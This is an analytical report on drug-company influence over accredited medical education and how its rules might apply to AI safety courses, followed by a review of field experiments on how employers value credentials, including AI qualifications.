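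Congress began investigating drug companies' influence on doctors' education in the 1960s, which led the profession to regulate that influence, according to *Global Forum on Quality Assurance in CE/CPD*. ACCME adopted its first standards on company funding in 1992 and revised them in 2004 and 2020. The 1992 standards did not stop Parke-Davis, since the gabapentin documents date mostly from 1994 to 1998.

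### How much companies pay now

Accredited providers of continuing medical education took in $3.85 billion in 2025, according to ACCME (2026). Of this, $842 million (22%) was commercial support, meaning grants from companies that sell healthcare products. About 80% of that support went to publishing and education companies. Medical schools received $65 million of it, which made up 18% of their income from continuing education.

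ACCME stresses that only 7% of courses and other activities had commercial support. But those activities accounted for 22% of doctors' attendances, because they averaged 273 doctors each, compared with 76 for the others.

Advertising and exhibitions brought in another $847 million, which ACCME does not count as commercial support. Adriane Fugh-Berman objects in *Industry-funded medical education is always promotion* (2021) that companies are unlikely to rent a stand at an event that conflicts with their marketing. She is a professor at Georgetown University who gives paid expert evidence for people suing drug companies. If all the advertisers and exhibitors had something to sell to doctors, companies with a commercial interest supplied 44% of providers' income.

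### What the rules require

ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) bar any company whose main business is making or selling healthcare products for patients from becoming an accredited provider or running a course jointly with one. They also bar the company's subsidiaries, however separate they are, and marketing firms that work for such companies. The rule on marketing firms would probably exclude those that both taught doctors about gabapentin and helped to market it.

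The companies' owners and employees may not plan, teach or evaluate a course, with three exceptions. They may teach a subject unrelated to their employer's business. They may teach basic science or research methods if they do not recommend treatments. They may show doctors how to operate a medical device, but not advise on whether to use it. The first exception is narrow because ACCME's *Examples of content that is/is not related to the business lines* (2025) treats content as related to a company's business if it gives someone any opportunity to favour the company or its products.

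A professor who consults for a drug company is not its employee and may still teach. Everyone who controls content must tell the provider about every financial tie to such companies in the past 24 months, however small. The provider decides which ties are relevant and must take steps to prevent bias before the person starts work. It might have an expert without such ties check the slides. Before the course, the provider must tell learners the speaker's name, the company, the type of relationship and that it has taken steps to prevent bias. It does not have to disclose the amount, so learners may be unable to tell whether a speaker received $200 or $200,000.

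The provider must also control the money. It signs an agreement with the company before the course starts, decides how to spend the grant and keeps accounts. The company may not pay speakers or hotels directly. Grants can make a course cheaper for everyone, but cannot cover individual learners' travel. Course materials may not carry company logos, and companies may not market their products in the room within 30 minutes of a session. Providers need learners' consent to share learners' contact details with a company.

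ACCME checks compliance when it decides whether to accredit a provider, normally for four years. It can require a progress report, put the provider on probation or withdraw accreditation. Of the 150 providers it decided on in 2025, 1% were put on probation or lost their accreditation. Standard accreditation went to 75%, but 29% of those had to submit a progress report. Problems with teachers' ties to industry were the most common reason for both probation and progress reports.

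These figures could mean that most providers follow the rules or that ACCME is lenient. Fugh-Berman points out that ACCME depends on payments from the providers it oversees. Still, losing accreditation is a serious threat because state licensing boards often defer to ACCME's system. ACCME's chief executive told the Senate this in 2009 and also called the system voluntary and self-regulated (Kopelow, 2009).

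### Evidence that sponsors influence prescribing

The best-known study of prescribing, *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding* (Bowman and Pearle, 1988), surveyed 374 doctors who attended three courses, each funded mainly by a different drug company. The doctors reported their prescribing just before the course and again six months later. Overall, the changes favoured the sponsors' drugs.

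Two of the courses covered calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, and had competing sponsors. *Using CME to Build Market Share* (Carlat Psychiatry Blog, 2008) reports that after the course sponsored by the maker of Procardia, that drug's share of new prescriptions in the class rose from 47.9% to 53.5%. After the course sponsored by the maker of Cardizem, Cardizem's share rose from 31.4% to 50.1%, and Procardia's fell to 29.3%. A general shift toward one of these drugs would not easily explain why each sponsor's drug gained the most after its own course.

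An earlier study of the same two courses, *The Impact of Drug Company Funding on the Content* (Bowman, 1986), suggests how this could have happened. The sponsor's drug accounted for 31% of all drug mentions in one course and 60% in the other, and speakers were more likely to describe its effects as positive. The university already had guidelines meant to prevent such bias.

The prescribing study has serious weaknesses. It relied on doctors' own reports and did not compare them with doctors who had not attended. Response rates ranged from 43% to 73% in two of the courses, and the researchers could not match individual doctors' answers before and after. Sales representatives could also have visited the doctors in the meantime. Companies still have many other ways to reach prescribers. University of Toronto's *Pharma companies sponsored over a million events for U.S. health professionals* reports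 more than 1.1 million sponsored events in one year.

ACCME commissioned Ronald Cervero of the University of Georgia to review the research. MM+M (2008), a medical marketing magazine, reported that he found "no evidence to support or refute" the claim that company support biases accredited courses. ACCME also paid for an update by Cervero and Gaines, *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*. According to Policy & Medicine's *ACCME CME Literature Review Demonstrates the Effectiveness of CME* (2014), Cervero still found no study that had specifically measured the effect of company support on bias in accredited courses.

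The Carlat Psychiatry Blog accused the first review of playing down Bowman and Pearle's results. Those results are some evidence of bias, but they cannot show how courses under today's rules affect prescribing. A change in prescribing also doesn't necessarily harm patients. *The Role of Industry Interactions with the ACG* (2012) notes that, according to the first review, courses clearly change what doctors prescribe, but nobody had studied whether patients benefited. If a sponsor's drug is better than the alternatives, a course that increases its use could help patients.

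### Why learners' ratings are weak evidence

Much of the evidence against bias comes from asking doctors whether they noticed any. The Cleveland Clinic, a large academic medical centre, analysed 346 activities with 95,429 participants in 2007 (Policy & Medicine, *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference*). Between 97.3% and 99.2% of participants who answered said their activity was satisfactorily free of commercial bias, and company support made no significant difference to their answers (MM+M). *Commercial influence and learner-perceived bias in continuing medical education* (Steinman, Boscardin and colleagues, 2010) also used attendees' evaluation forms to study 213 university courses.

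These studies are large, but learners can easily miss bias. They may notice a logo or brand name, but they can't notice that a speaker left out a side effect unless they already know about it.

Suppose that 30% of sponsored courses are biased and 10% of other courses are. If 5% of learners report bias in a biased course and 3% report it in an unbiased one, the overall reporting rates would be 3.6% for sponsored courses and 3.2% for the others. A survey of learners would show almost no difference, even though bias is three times as common in the sponsored courses.

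In *Marketing Messages in Continuing Medical Education (CME) Modules on Binge-Eating Disorder (BED)*, Jung and Fugh-Berman (2020) looked for every online course on the disorder in 2015 and found 27. All were accredited, and Shire, which made the only approved drug for the disorder, funded them all. The drug is an amphetamine, but no course mentioned that it can cause addiction, heart attacks, strokes and death. One slide appeared in 11 courses, and speakers at different institutions used identical slides, which suggests a common source.

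Goodwin, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Increase your Confidence in Opioid Prescribing*, studied online courses that opioid makers funded under an FDA requirement meant to reduce inappropriate prescribing and abuse. They identified ten recurring themes in the courses, all at least partly at odds with federal guidelines. One was that there is no group of patients for whom opioids are entirely inappropriate.

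Infeld, Bell and colleagues (2019) reported a pilot experiment in *Continuing Medical Education and the Marketing of Fentanyl for Breakthrough Pain*. By Fugh-Berman's account, they randomly assigned participants to read either a course text sponsored by a maker of fentanyl, a strong opioid, or a clinical guideline with no industry funding. Those who read the sponsored text mostly didn't mention addiction or other serious harms when they summarised it. But the two texts differed in more than their funding, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

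Fugh-Berman co-wrote all three studies. The researchers knew who had funded the courses, and judging a theme involves some interpretation, although anyone can check whether a course mentions addiction. The courses in the first two studies also predate the current standards. It would be useful to remove the sponsors' names from recent courses and have independent experts score them against a list of each drug's known harms.

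Most of the newest studies of prescribing are about payments to doctors rather than courses. BMJ Group's *Most US neurologists prescribing MS drugs have received pharma industry cash* reports that doctors who received a payment from a company that year were 34% more likely to prescribe its drugs. The study was observational, so companies may have paid doctors who already liked their products.

### Disclosure compared with separation

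The ACCME rules protect learners by keeping the company away from the content and by requiring that speakers' interests be disclosed. Disclosure still leaves learners to allow for any bias themselves.

Disclosure takes little effort, but it is often incomplete. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting* (Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues, 2022) compared surgeons' disclosures at a 2019 conference with Open Payments, a federal database in which companies report what they pay doctors. It found inconsistencies for 482 of 1,380 surgeons (35%). *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference* found that only six of 163 invited speakers at an international dental conference disclosed any potential financial conflict, and none gave details.

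Even accurate disclosure might not have helped doctors who took the binge-eating courses. Seven of the 16 presenters reported consulting fees from Shire, but every course left out the drug's serious harms. A doctor who trusted only the other nine presenters would still not have learned of those harms.

These courses were also formally independent of Shire, which gave grants to accredited providers that were responsible for the content. But a provider that hopes for another grant may avoid displeasing the company even if no one tells it to. Fugh-Berman would ban "unrestricted" grants for this reason.

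Pooling money from several companies would reduce each company's influence, but not the influence of interests they share. A consortium of manufacturers funded the opioid courses, and every member benefited if doctors considered opioids a suitable treatment for chronic pain. Similarly, a fund supported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might keep a course from favouring one company's models, but not from favouring the industry as a whole.

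### Applying the rules to AI safety courses

| Medical rule | Version for AI safety | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell healthcare products cannot be accredited providers | Companies that sell AI models cannot issue the credential | Yes, if it covers firms like Google, whose main business is advertising |
| Their employees cannot plan or teach courses | AI company staff cannot choose the syllabus or lecture on AI risks | Only partly, because many of the experts work there |
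| Teachers disclose two years of financial ties | Teachers disclose jobs, fees, grants, shares and free computing | Yes, but outsiders could not check it against a public database |
| The provider controls the grant | The university controls money and model access under a written agreement | Yes |
| Marketing stays out of the classroom | So does recruitment, and companies get students' names only with consent | Yes |
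| The accreditor can punish the provider | An accreditor checks contracts and course materials | Not yet, because no such accreditor exists |

The rules on money would be the easiest to adopt. The University of California San Diego named Thinking Machines as its course's sponsor. Under these rules, it would also have to sign an agreement in advance and record what it received, and it could publish both the agreement and the record.

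Disclosure rules would need to treat shares carefully. ACCME counts anyone who holds shares in a private company as an owner, but it does not count ordinary shareholders in a public company as owners. Under that definition, a professor who left a private AI company but kept shares in it could not teach a course related to its business.

AI safety education would also need a wider definition of a conflict of interest, because ACCME's rules concern companies with products to sell and would not cover a charity like Coefficient Giving. Such a funder could at least agree not to choose the speakers or approve the reading list.

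Enforcement is the largest gap. Doctors need accredited courses to keep their licences, so a provider that loses accreditation loses customers. AI safety researchers need no licence, so a university could ignore the rules without losing students. Employers could create some pressure by asking to see a course's funding agreement before they give weight to its certificate. An accreditor could also build on the commercial support clause in ASTM E2659.

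### What a ban on company staff would cost

The rule on employees would have prevented Barak, who disclosed his OpenAI job in his syllabus, from leading Harvard's course. It would also have excluded eight of the 11 guests he named, unless they kept to subjects the exceptions allow. Under the same rule, company mentors could not supervise fellows on questions about their employers' models.

Drug companies have long argued that excluding their experts would leave doctors poorly informed. *Framework for industry engagement and quality principles for industry-provided medical education*, which sets out the European industry's case, cites an estimate that half of medical knowledge goes out of date within five years. Policy & Medicine's *Bias in Non Commercially Supported CME Programs Still Small* (2013) describes a concern that ending company support would cut courses off from private research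 and make them more expensive.

This argument is stronger for AI. Independent doctors can study a drug in their own patients once it is on sale, but outside researchers cannot examine an AI company's unreleased models or see how it trained them. AI methods also change much faster than most treatments. A course without anyone from the companies might teach students to test for failures that developers have already fixed and leave out new ones.

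But a lot of AI safety teaching doesn't depend on inside knowledge. Students can reproduce published experiments, as students at Harvard did, and academics, government institutes and independent evaluators can teach them how. Former company staff could help too, if they had sold their shares.

Medicine's exceptions, which let drug company scientists teach research methods, suggest a compromise for AI safety education. An Anthropic researcher could explain how to test a model for deception but would not advise students on whether Anthropic's models were safe enough to release. An OpenAI engineer could show students how to use a monitoring tool, and someone else would discuss whether companies should rely on it.

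Medicine treats company consultants more leniently than company employees, and copying this in AI safety education would be a mistake. Fugh-Berman cites a study of 75 industry-funded courses on testosterone, 65 of which had at least one teacher who had worked for a company that made or marketed the drug. An AI company could likewise pay a professor as a consultant instead of an employee and keep much of its influence.

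The university could put someone with no financial tie to an AI company in charge of the syllabus and the marking, whoever the guest lecturers are. That person could check whether the guests' slides leave out objections, invite critics to reply, and set an exam question on the weaknesses of a guest's safety claims. To do this freely, they would need a salary that didn't depend on the companies' next grant.

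## Field experiments on how employers read credentials

Unless employers consider who issued a credential, they cannot press universities to adopt such rules. Economists have run experiments on how employers respond to several kinds of credentials, including certificates in AI skills. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on an AI safety or AI governance credential.

Most of these studies follow one of two designs. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies and randomly choose which applications list the credential. The applications are otherwise alike, so a consistent difference in employers' replies must come from the credential. In an encouragement experiment, researchers prompt a random half of a group of real certificate holders to display their certificates. The two halves are equally able on average, so if the prompted half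 finds more jobs, the prompt must be the reason.

A credential can be valuable because it gets its holder noticed, because holders do better work than other applicants, or because the course made them more able. A fellowship that admitted only excellent researchers and taught them nothing would still be a good guide to performance. A course could teach a great deal and still be useless on a CV if no recruiter had heard of it. Employers mainly need to know how well holders perform, while students deciding whether to pay for a course care more about getting noticed and learning.

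### Degrees from for-profit colleges

In 2016, David Deming and four other economists published a correspondence experiment on American for-profit colleges, many of which teach online. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, they sent 10,492 résumés to about 2,623 job openings between April and July 2014, and 8.2% received a response. Each employer got four résumés with different educational backgrounds. Deming (2017) explains in *An Experimental Study of the Value of Postsecondary Credentials* that the jobs were in business and healthcare in five large labour markets. The work histories came from real job seekers.

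For business jobs that required a bachelor's degree, employers called back 9.1% of applicants from unselective public universities. The rate was two percentage points (22%) lower for applicants with for-profit degrees, and lowest for those from big online colleges. A degree from a more selective public university made almost no difference, although the margin of error was about two points either way. For business jobs that didn't require a degree, employers were equally likely to call back every type of applicant, including those who had only finished high school.

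Employers therefore respond to who issued a degree, at least when the job requires one. The experiment can't show exactly what they disliked, because the online colleges in the sample were also for-profit. A boot camp that a company runs under a public university's name might avoid the penalty if recruiters don't know about the company.

The healthcare results are more relevant to professional certification. For jobs that didn't require a certificate, such as medical assistant, employers preferred applicants with certificates from public colleges to those with certificates from for-profit colleges. The type of college made no difference for jobs that required a certificate, such as practical nurse and pharmacy technician. Deming notes that these jobs often require a licence too. Employers could probably rely on the licensing exam and care less where an applicant trained. AI safety has no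 licence, so employers have more reason to care who issued a credential.

### Prompting Coursera learners to share certificates

*The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) describes an encouragement experiment with about 880,000 people who had earned certificates on Coursera, an online course platform, between September 2022 and March 2023. The learners lived in developing countries or had no college degree. They had studied business, computer science, data science or information technology, mostly in single courses.

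A randomly chosen half of the learners could add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile in two clicks and received up to two messages urging them to do so. The other half got no message and had to copy a link by hand. In September 2023, eight to 12 months after the learners were assigned to groups, the researchers collected the LinkedIn profiles of about 40,000 learners who had given Coursera their profile address.

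| Outcome | Without the prompt | Increase with the prompt (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the certificate to LinkedIn | About 17% | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Reported a new job | 17% | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Reported a new technology or management job | 13% | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| New job, least employable third | 11% | 1.3 | 0.2 to 2.3 |
| New job, most employable third | 32% | 0.4 | −1.9 to 2.6 |

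The paper's abstract gives the increase in sharing as 17 percentage points, but the results show a 17% increase from a low base. The prompt had its clearest effect on the learners who were least likely to find a job without it, but the intervals are too wide to establish that these learners gained more than the most employable third.

The effect on jobs is surprisingly large. Of every 100 people who got the prompt, about three shared a certificate because of it and one found a job because of it. If the prompt helped only by getting people to share, about one in three of the people it persuaded to share must have found a job because they shared. Athey and Palikot estimate that sharing raised these people's chance of finding any new job by 24 percentage points, with an interval from about zero to 50, and their chance of finding a technology or management job by 36 points.

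That is hard to believe of certificates that typically cost $29 to $99 for a single course. The messages were about boosting the learner's career, so they may also have led some people to apply for more jobs. Athey and Palikot checked whether the prompt had made people fill in more of their LinkedIn profiles and found almost no difference. The effect also remained when they counted only jobs that started at least four months later. These checks make it less likely that the effect came only from people updating their profiles, but they can't rule out extra job applications.

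Both groups had earned certificates, so a difference in what they had learned can't explain the result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing a certificate can help someone get noticed. Athey and Palikot did not measure how well people did in their new jobs.

### Two British tests of AI qualifications

For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to British employers and randomly added advanced AI qualifications to some of them. The job advertisements had not asked for these qualifications, and listing them made no significant difference to callbacks overall. *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, notes that the data predate ChatGPT and cover only entry-level jobs.

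Applicants with AI qualifications did better in two of the six job functions. In marketing, 24% got some kind of positive reply, compared with 12% of other applicants, and in engineering the figures were 20% and 8%. The blog post warns that testing many groups will produce some differences by chance. If the qualifications had no effect anywhere, the chance of at least one result this strong among six independent functions would be about 26%, but the chance of two would be only 3%. The effect in these two fields may therefore be real, though neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level when the researchers counted only interview invitations.

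The experiment could also have missed a modest overall effect. If about 10% of applicants normally got an interview, the margin of error for a sample this size would be more than three percentage points. Deming and his colleagues, who sent almost nine times as many résumés, could detect a difference of two percentage points.

Firpo and colleagues surveyed more than 700 professionals with hiring experience to check whether employers had overlooked the qualifications. The respondents did notice them, and took them as a sign of better technical skills but weaker social skills. That impression could hurt an applicant for an AI governance job, who would have to persuade engineers and lawyers to change their plans.

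Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, ran a similar test in England with a different result. Graduates who had studied AI were significantly more likely to get interviews, and the jobs paid more. Anglia Ruskin University's *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door* reports that the pay offered was 12% higher for men and 13% higher for women. Large firms also favoured these applicants more than small and medium-sized firms did, by 36 percentage points.

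That gap is more than four times the overall response rate to résumés in the American degree experiment. The English employers must have been unusually willing to interview people, so the effect could be much smaller in a crowded job market. The two British experiments may also have produced different results because they used different jobs, employers or qualifications.

### Certificates compared with applicants' own claims

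An employer who sees an AI certificate may be responding to the skill it names rather than to the certificate. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) tried to separate the two in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*. In August and September 2025, they showed pairs of invented CVs for office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer jobs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and asked which applicant they would rather interview. Some CVs listed no AI skills, some listed AI skills the applicant claimed to have, and others listed a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

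When two applicants had similar backgrounds, recruiters chose the one with a company certificate 62% of the time and the one with a university certificate 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if recruiters had no preference. Applicants who only claimed to have AI skills did almost as well, and most of the differences between the claim and the certificates were not statistically significant. The university certificates included one from Oxford, so a famous name probably didn't add much to the claim.

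The researchers report an exception that their own figures do not support. They say that for office assistants with less education, a university certificate was significantly better than an applicant's own claim. The certificate multiplied an applicant's odds of selection by about 2.8 and the claim by about 2.5, a difference well within the margin of error. They also tested older and less educated applicants in all three jobs, and in each of these six groups a LinkedIn certificate helped less than an applicant's own claim.

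One possible explanation is that the CVs with self-reported skills also mentioned AI in their job descriptions. Recruiters may have taken this as evidence of experience, which can count for more than a short course. Chase Norlin, who runs the cybersecurity firm Transmosis, told The Washington Times (2025) that technology employers think certificates confirm only a "baseline understanding" and want real work experience.

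How often recruiters used AI themselves mattered more than the type of credential. Recruiters who used AI at least weekly chose software engineers with AI skills almost 75% of the time, compared with just over 50% for those who used it monthly or less.

The choices were hypothetical, so recruiters lost nothing by choosing badly. A Microsoft institute funded the study, and Microsoft gains if people think AI skills help them find jobs. Microsoft also owns LinkedIn, although the results for LinkedIn's certificates were not flattering.

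If real employers behave the same way, an issuer with a demanding exam will struggle to charge more for it, because a free claim works nearly as well.

### Pay after earning a credential

The Burning Glass Institute, a non-profit that studies careers, has tried to find out which credentials are followed by better pay. In *Holding Credentials Accountable To Outcomes*, Sigelman, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used the institute's database of 65 million American career histories, which covers about 40% of the workforce. The institute assessed 23,444 credentials from 2,056 providers, according to Workshift's *Inference and Evidence*. It compared each credential's holders with people in the same role who had similar education and demographics but had not earned the credential.

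By this measure, 12% of the credentials brought a significant pay rise holders would not otherwise have had. The Washington Times gives the threshold as 10%. Only 18% of people who earned a credential were likely to get a rise their peers did not. The best tenth of credentials brought much larger gains, nearly $5,000 a year, according to *Holding New Credentials Accountable for Outcomes* (2025), a summary by the American Enterprise Institute, the think tank that co-produced the report.

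According to the summary, over 1.1 million credentials are available "but only 12 percent" deliver significant gains, although the institute had assessed only about 2% of them. The total, or at least the count, has since grown. SkillsRight's *How Employers Use Non-Degree Credentials to Compete for Talent* cites more than 1.85 million credentials from over 134,000 providers. This data therefore has no pay record for the great majority of credentials, and a certificate as new as TAISE would have had little time to build one.

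The institute also estimates most people's pay rather than observing it. It bases the estimates on their employer, experience, region and other details of the job, using sources such as Glassdoor and official wage surveys. It told Workshift that a significant majority of its estimates came within 2% to 5% of Florida's wage records. But a model like this can detect a move to a better-paid job more easily than a pay rise for good work in the same job, so it is a poor guide to performance.

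The comparison group is another weakness. Kyle Albert, who studies non-degree credentials at George Washington University, told Workshift that people who pursue credentials may simply be more motivated. He also said that other researchers can't check the results because the institute owns the data. The institute wants states to use its index when they decide which courses to fund, so it benefits if people trust the figures.

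The share of credentials that look worthwhile also depends on what counts as success. When *Measuring What Matters* (Andreason, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also counted career moves and entry into a new field, the share rose from one in eight to about one in three, but the other 69% still offered minimal value.

Mark Schneider, who co-wrote the 2025 report, told The Washington Times that a prestigious university or reputable company was not enough to show a credential's value. The Hunt Institute's *Do College Credentials Pay Off?* cites Stanford's project management certificate, which brought its holders no wage gain. That result gives students good reason to hesitate before paying for the name. Employers can infer less from it, because a certificate popular with managers who are already well paid might bring no raise even if its holders are excellent.

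*The Market Value of Non-Degree Credentials* (Brookings, 2025) comes closer to separating signalling from skill. It uses 37.7 million American résumés to compare credentials relevant to the holder's job with irrelevant ones. A worker's first relevant credential was associated with 3.8% higher pay, and a first irrelevant one with 1.8%. Each further relevant credential added about 1%, while further irrelevant ones added no significant amount.

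Brookings treats the 1.8% gain from irrelevant credentials as a sign that employers reward the credential itself, since an irrelevant certificate is unlikely to make an accountant better at accounting. The extra gain from relevant credentials could then reflect useful skills. This interpretation is reasonable, but workers' motivation could explain part of both gains. Workers without a bachelor's degree gained most; their pay was 6.8% higher after a first relevant credential. The least employable Coursera learners also had the clearest gains, so credentials may help most when applicants have little else to show employers.

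The table sets out what each study can establish about a credential.

| Study | Does it get the holder noticed? | Do holders perform better? | Did the course make them more able? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deming and colleagues | Tested with real vacancies | Not tested | Not tested |
| Athey and Palikot | Tested through new jobs | Not tested | Not tested |
| Firpo and colleagues | Tested with real vacancies | Not tested | Not tested |
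| Drydakis | Tested with real vacancies | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stephany and colleagues | Tested with hypothetical choices | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sigelman and colleagues | Pay mixes all three | Pay mixes all three | Pay mixes all three |
| Brookings | Partly separated from skill | Only through pay | Only through pay |

Correspondence experiments can never fill the two right-hand columns, because the applicants don't exist and can't start work.

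### Specialised AI safety employers

These results probably don't apply well to AI companies' safety teams and specialist research institutes. Deming and his colleagues used a job board with 32,000 new vacancies a day, where a recruiter may spend very little time on each résumé. A safety team hires few people, can set its own tests and often knows someone who has worked with the applicant. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted references from such people more than credentials, so a certificate would add little for an applicant who had such a reference.

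An outsider without such contacts might gain more, as the least employable Coursera learners seemed to. But those learners were looking for ordinary technology and management jobs, while the outsider would compete with former fellows who have research and references.

A correspondence experiment in this field would be difficult. Detecting a rise in callbacks from 9% to 12% would take roughly 1,600 applications in each group, probably far more than the number of suitable vacancies. Detecting even a doubling to 18% would take about 220 in each group. Small teams would waste time on fictitious applicants, and one call to a supposed mentor could expose the experiment.

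Issuers could avoid the deception by copying the Coursera design. The Cloud Security Alliance or the IAPP could prompt a random half of its new credential holders to display their badge, then compare the two groups' jobs a year later. But an issuer would need about 23,000 people in each group to detect an effect as small as Coursera's. A stronger intervention, such as sending the badge directly to employers with the holder's permission, might have a larger effect, which would take fewer people to detect.

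### Firms hiring their first AI governance staff

A hospital or insurer hiring its first AI governance officer is much more like the employers in these experiments. It may advertise online, receive many similar CVs and leave the first selection to a general recruiter. A credential such as the AIGP could well get an applicant noticed, especially if the recruiter uses AI. The English experiment suggests that smaller firms would be less interested.

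Many firms may not know how to evaluate such a credential. OneTen's *Credential Fluency* (2026) reports that when companies stopped requiring degrees, the share of their hires with non-degree credentials rose by only two percentage points. Sigelman, who runs the Burning Glass Institute, argues that employers lack the tools to tell which credentials signal real value. His institute offers such a tool, but a hospital can't use the tool's pay data to determine whether an applicant would notice a flaw in a diagnostic system.

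A firm like this is also slow to discover that it has hired the wrong person. A research team can read a new colleague's experiments within weeks, but a hospital with no other AI specialist might find out only when a regulator asks for its records. The hospital could reduce this risk by paying an outside specialist to set and mark a short task for its finalists, such as reviewing the documents for an AI system it already uses. The specialist should not work for a company that trained any of the candidates or sells the system.
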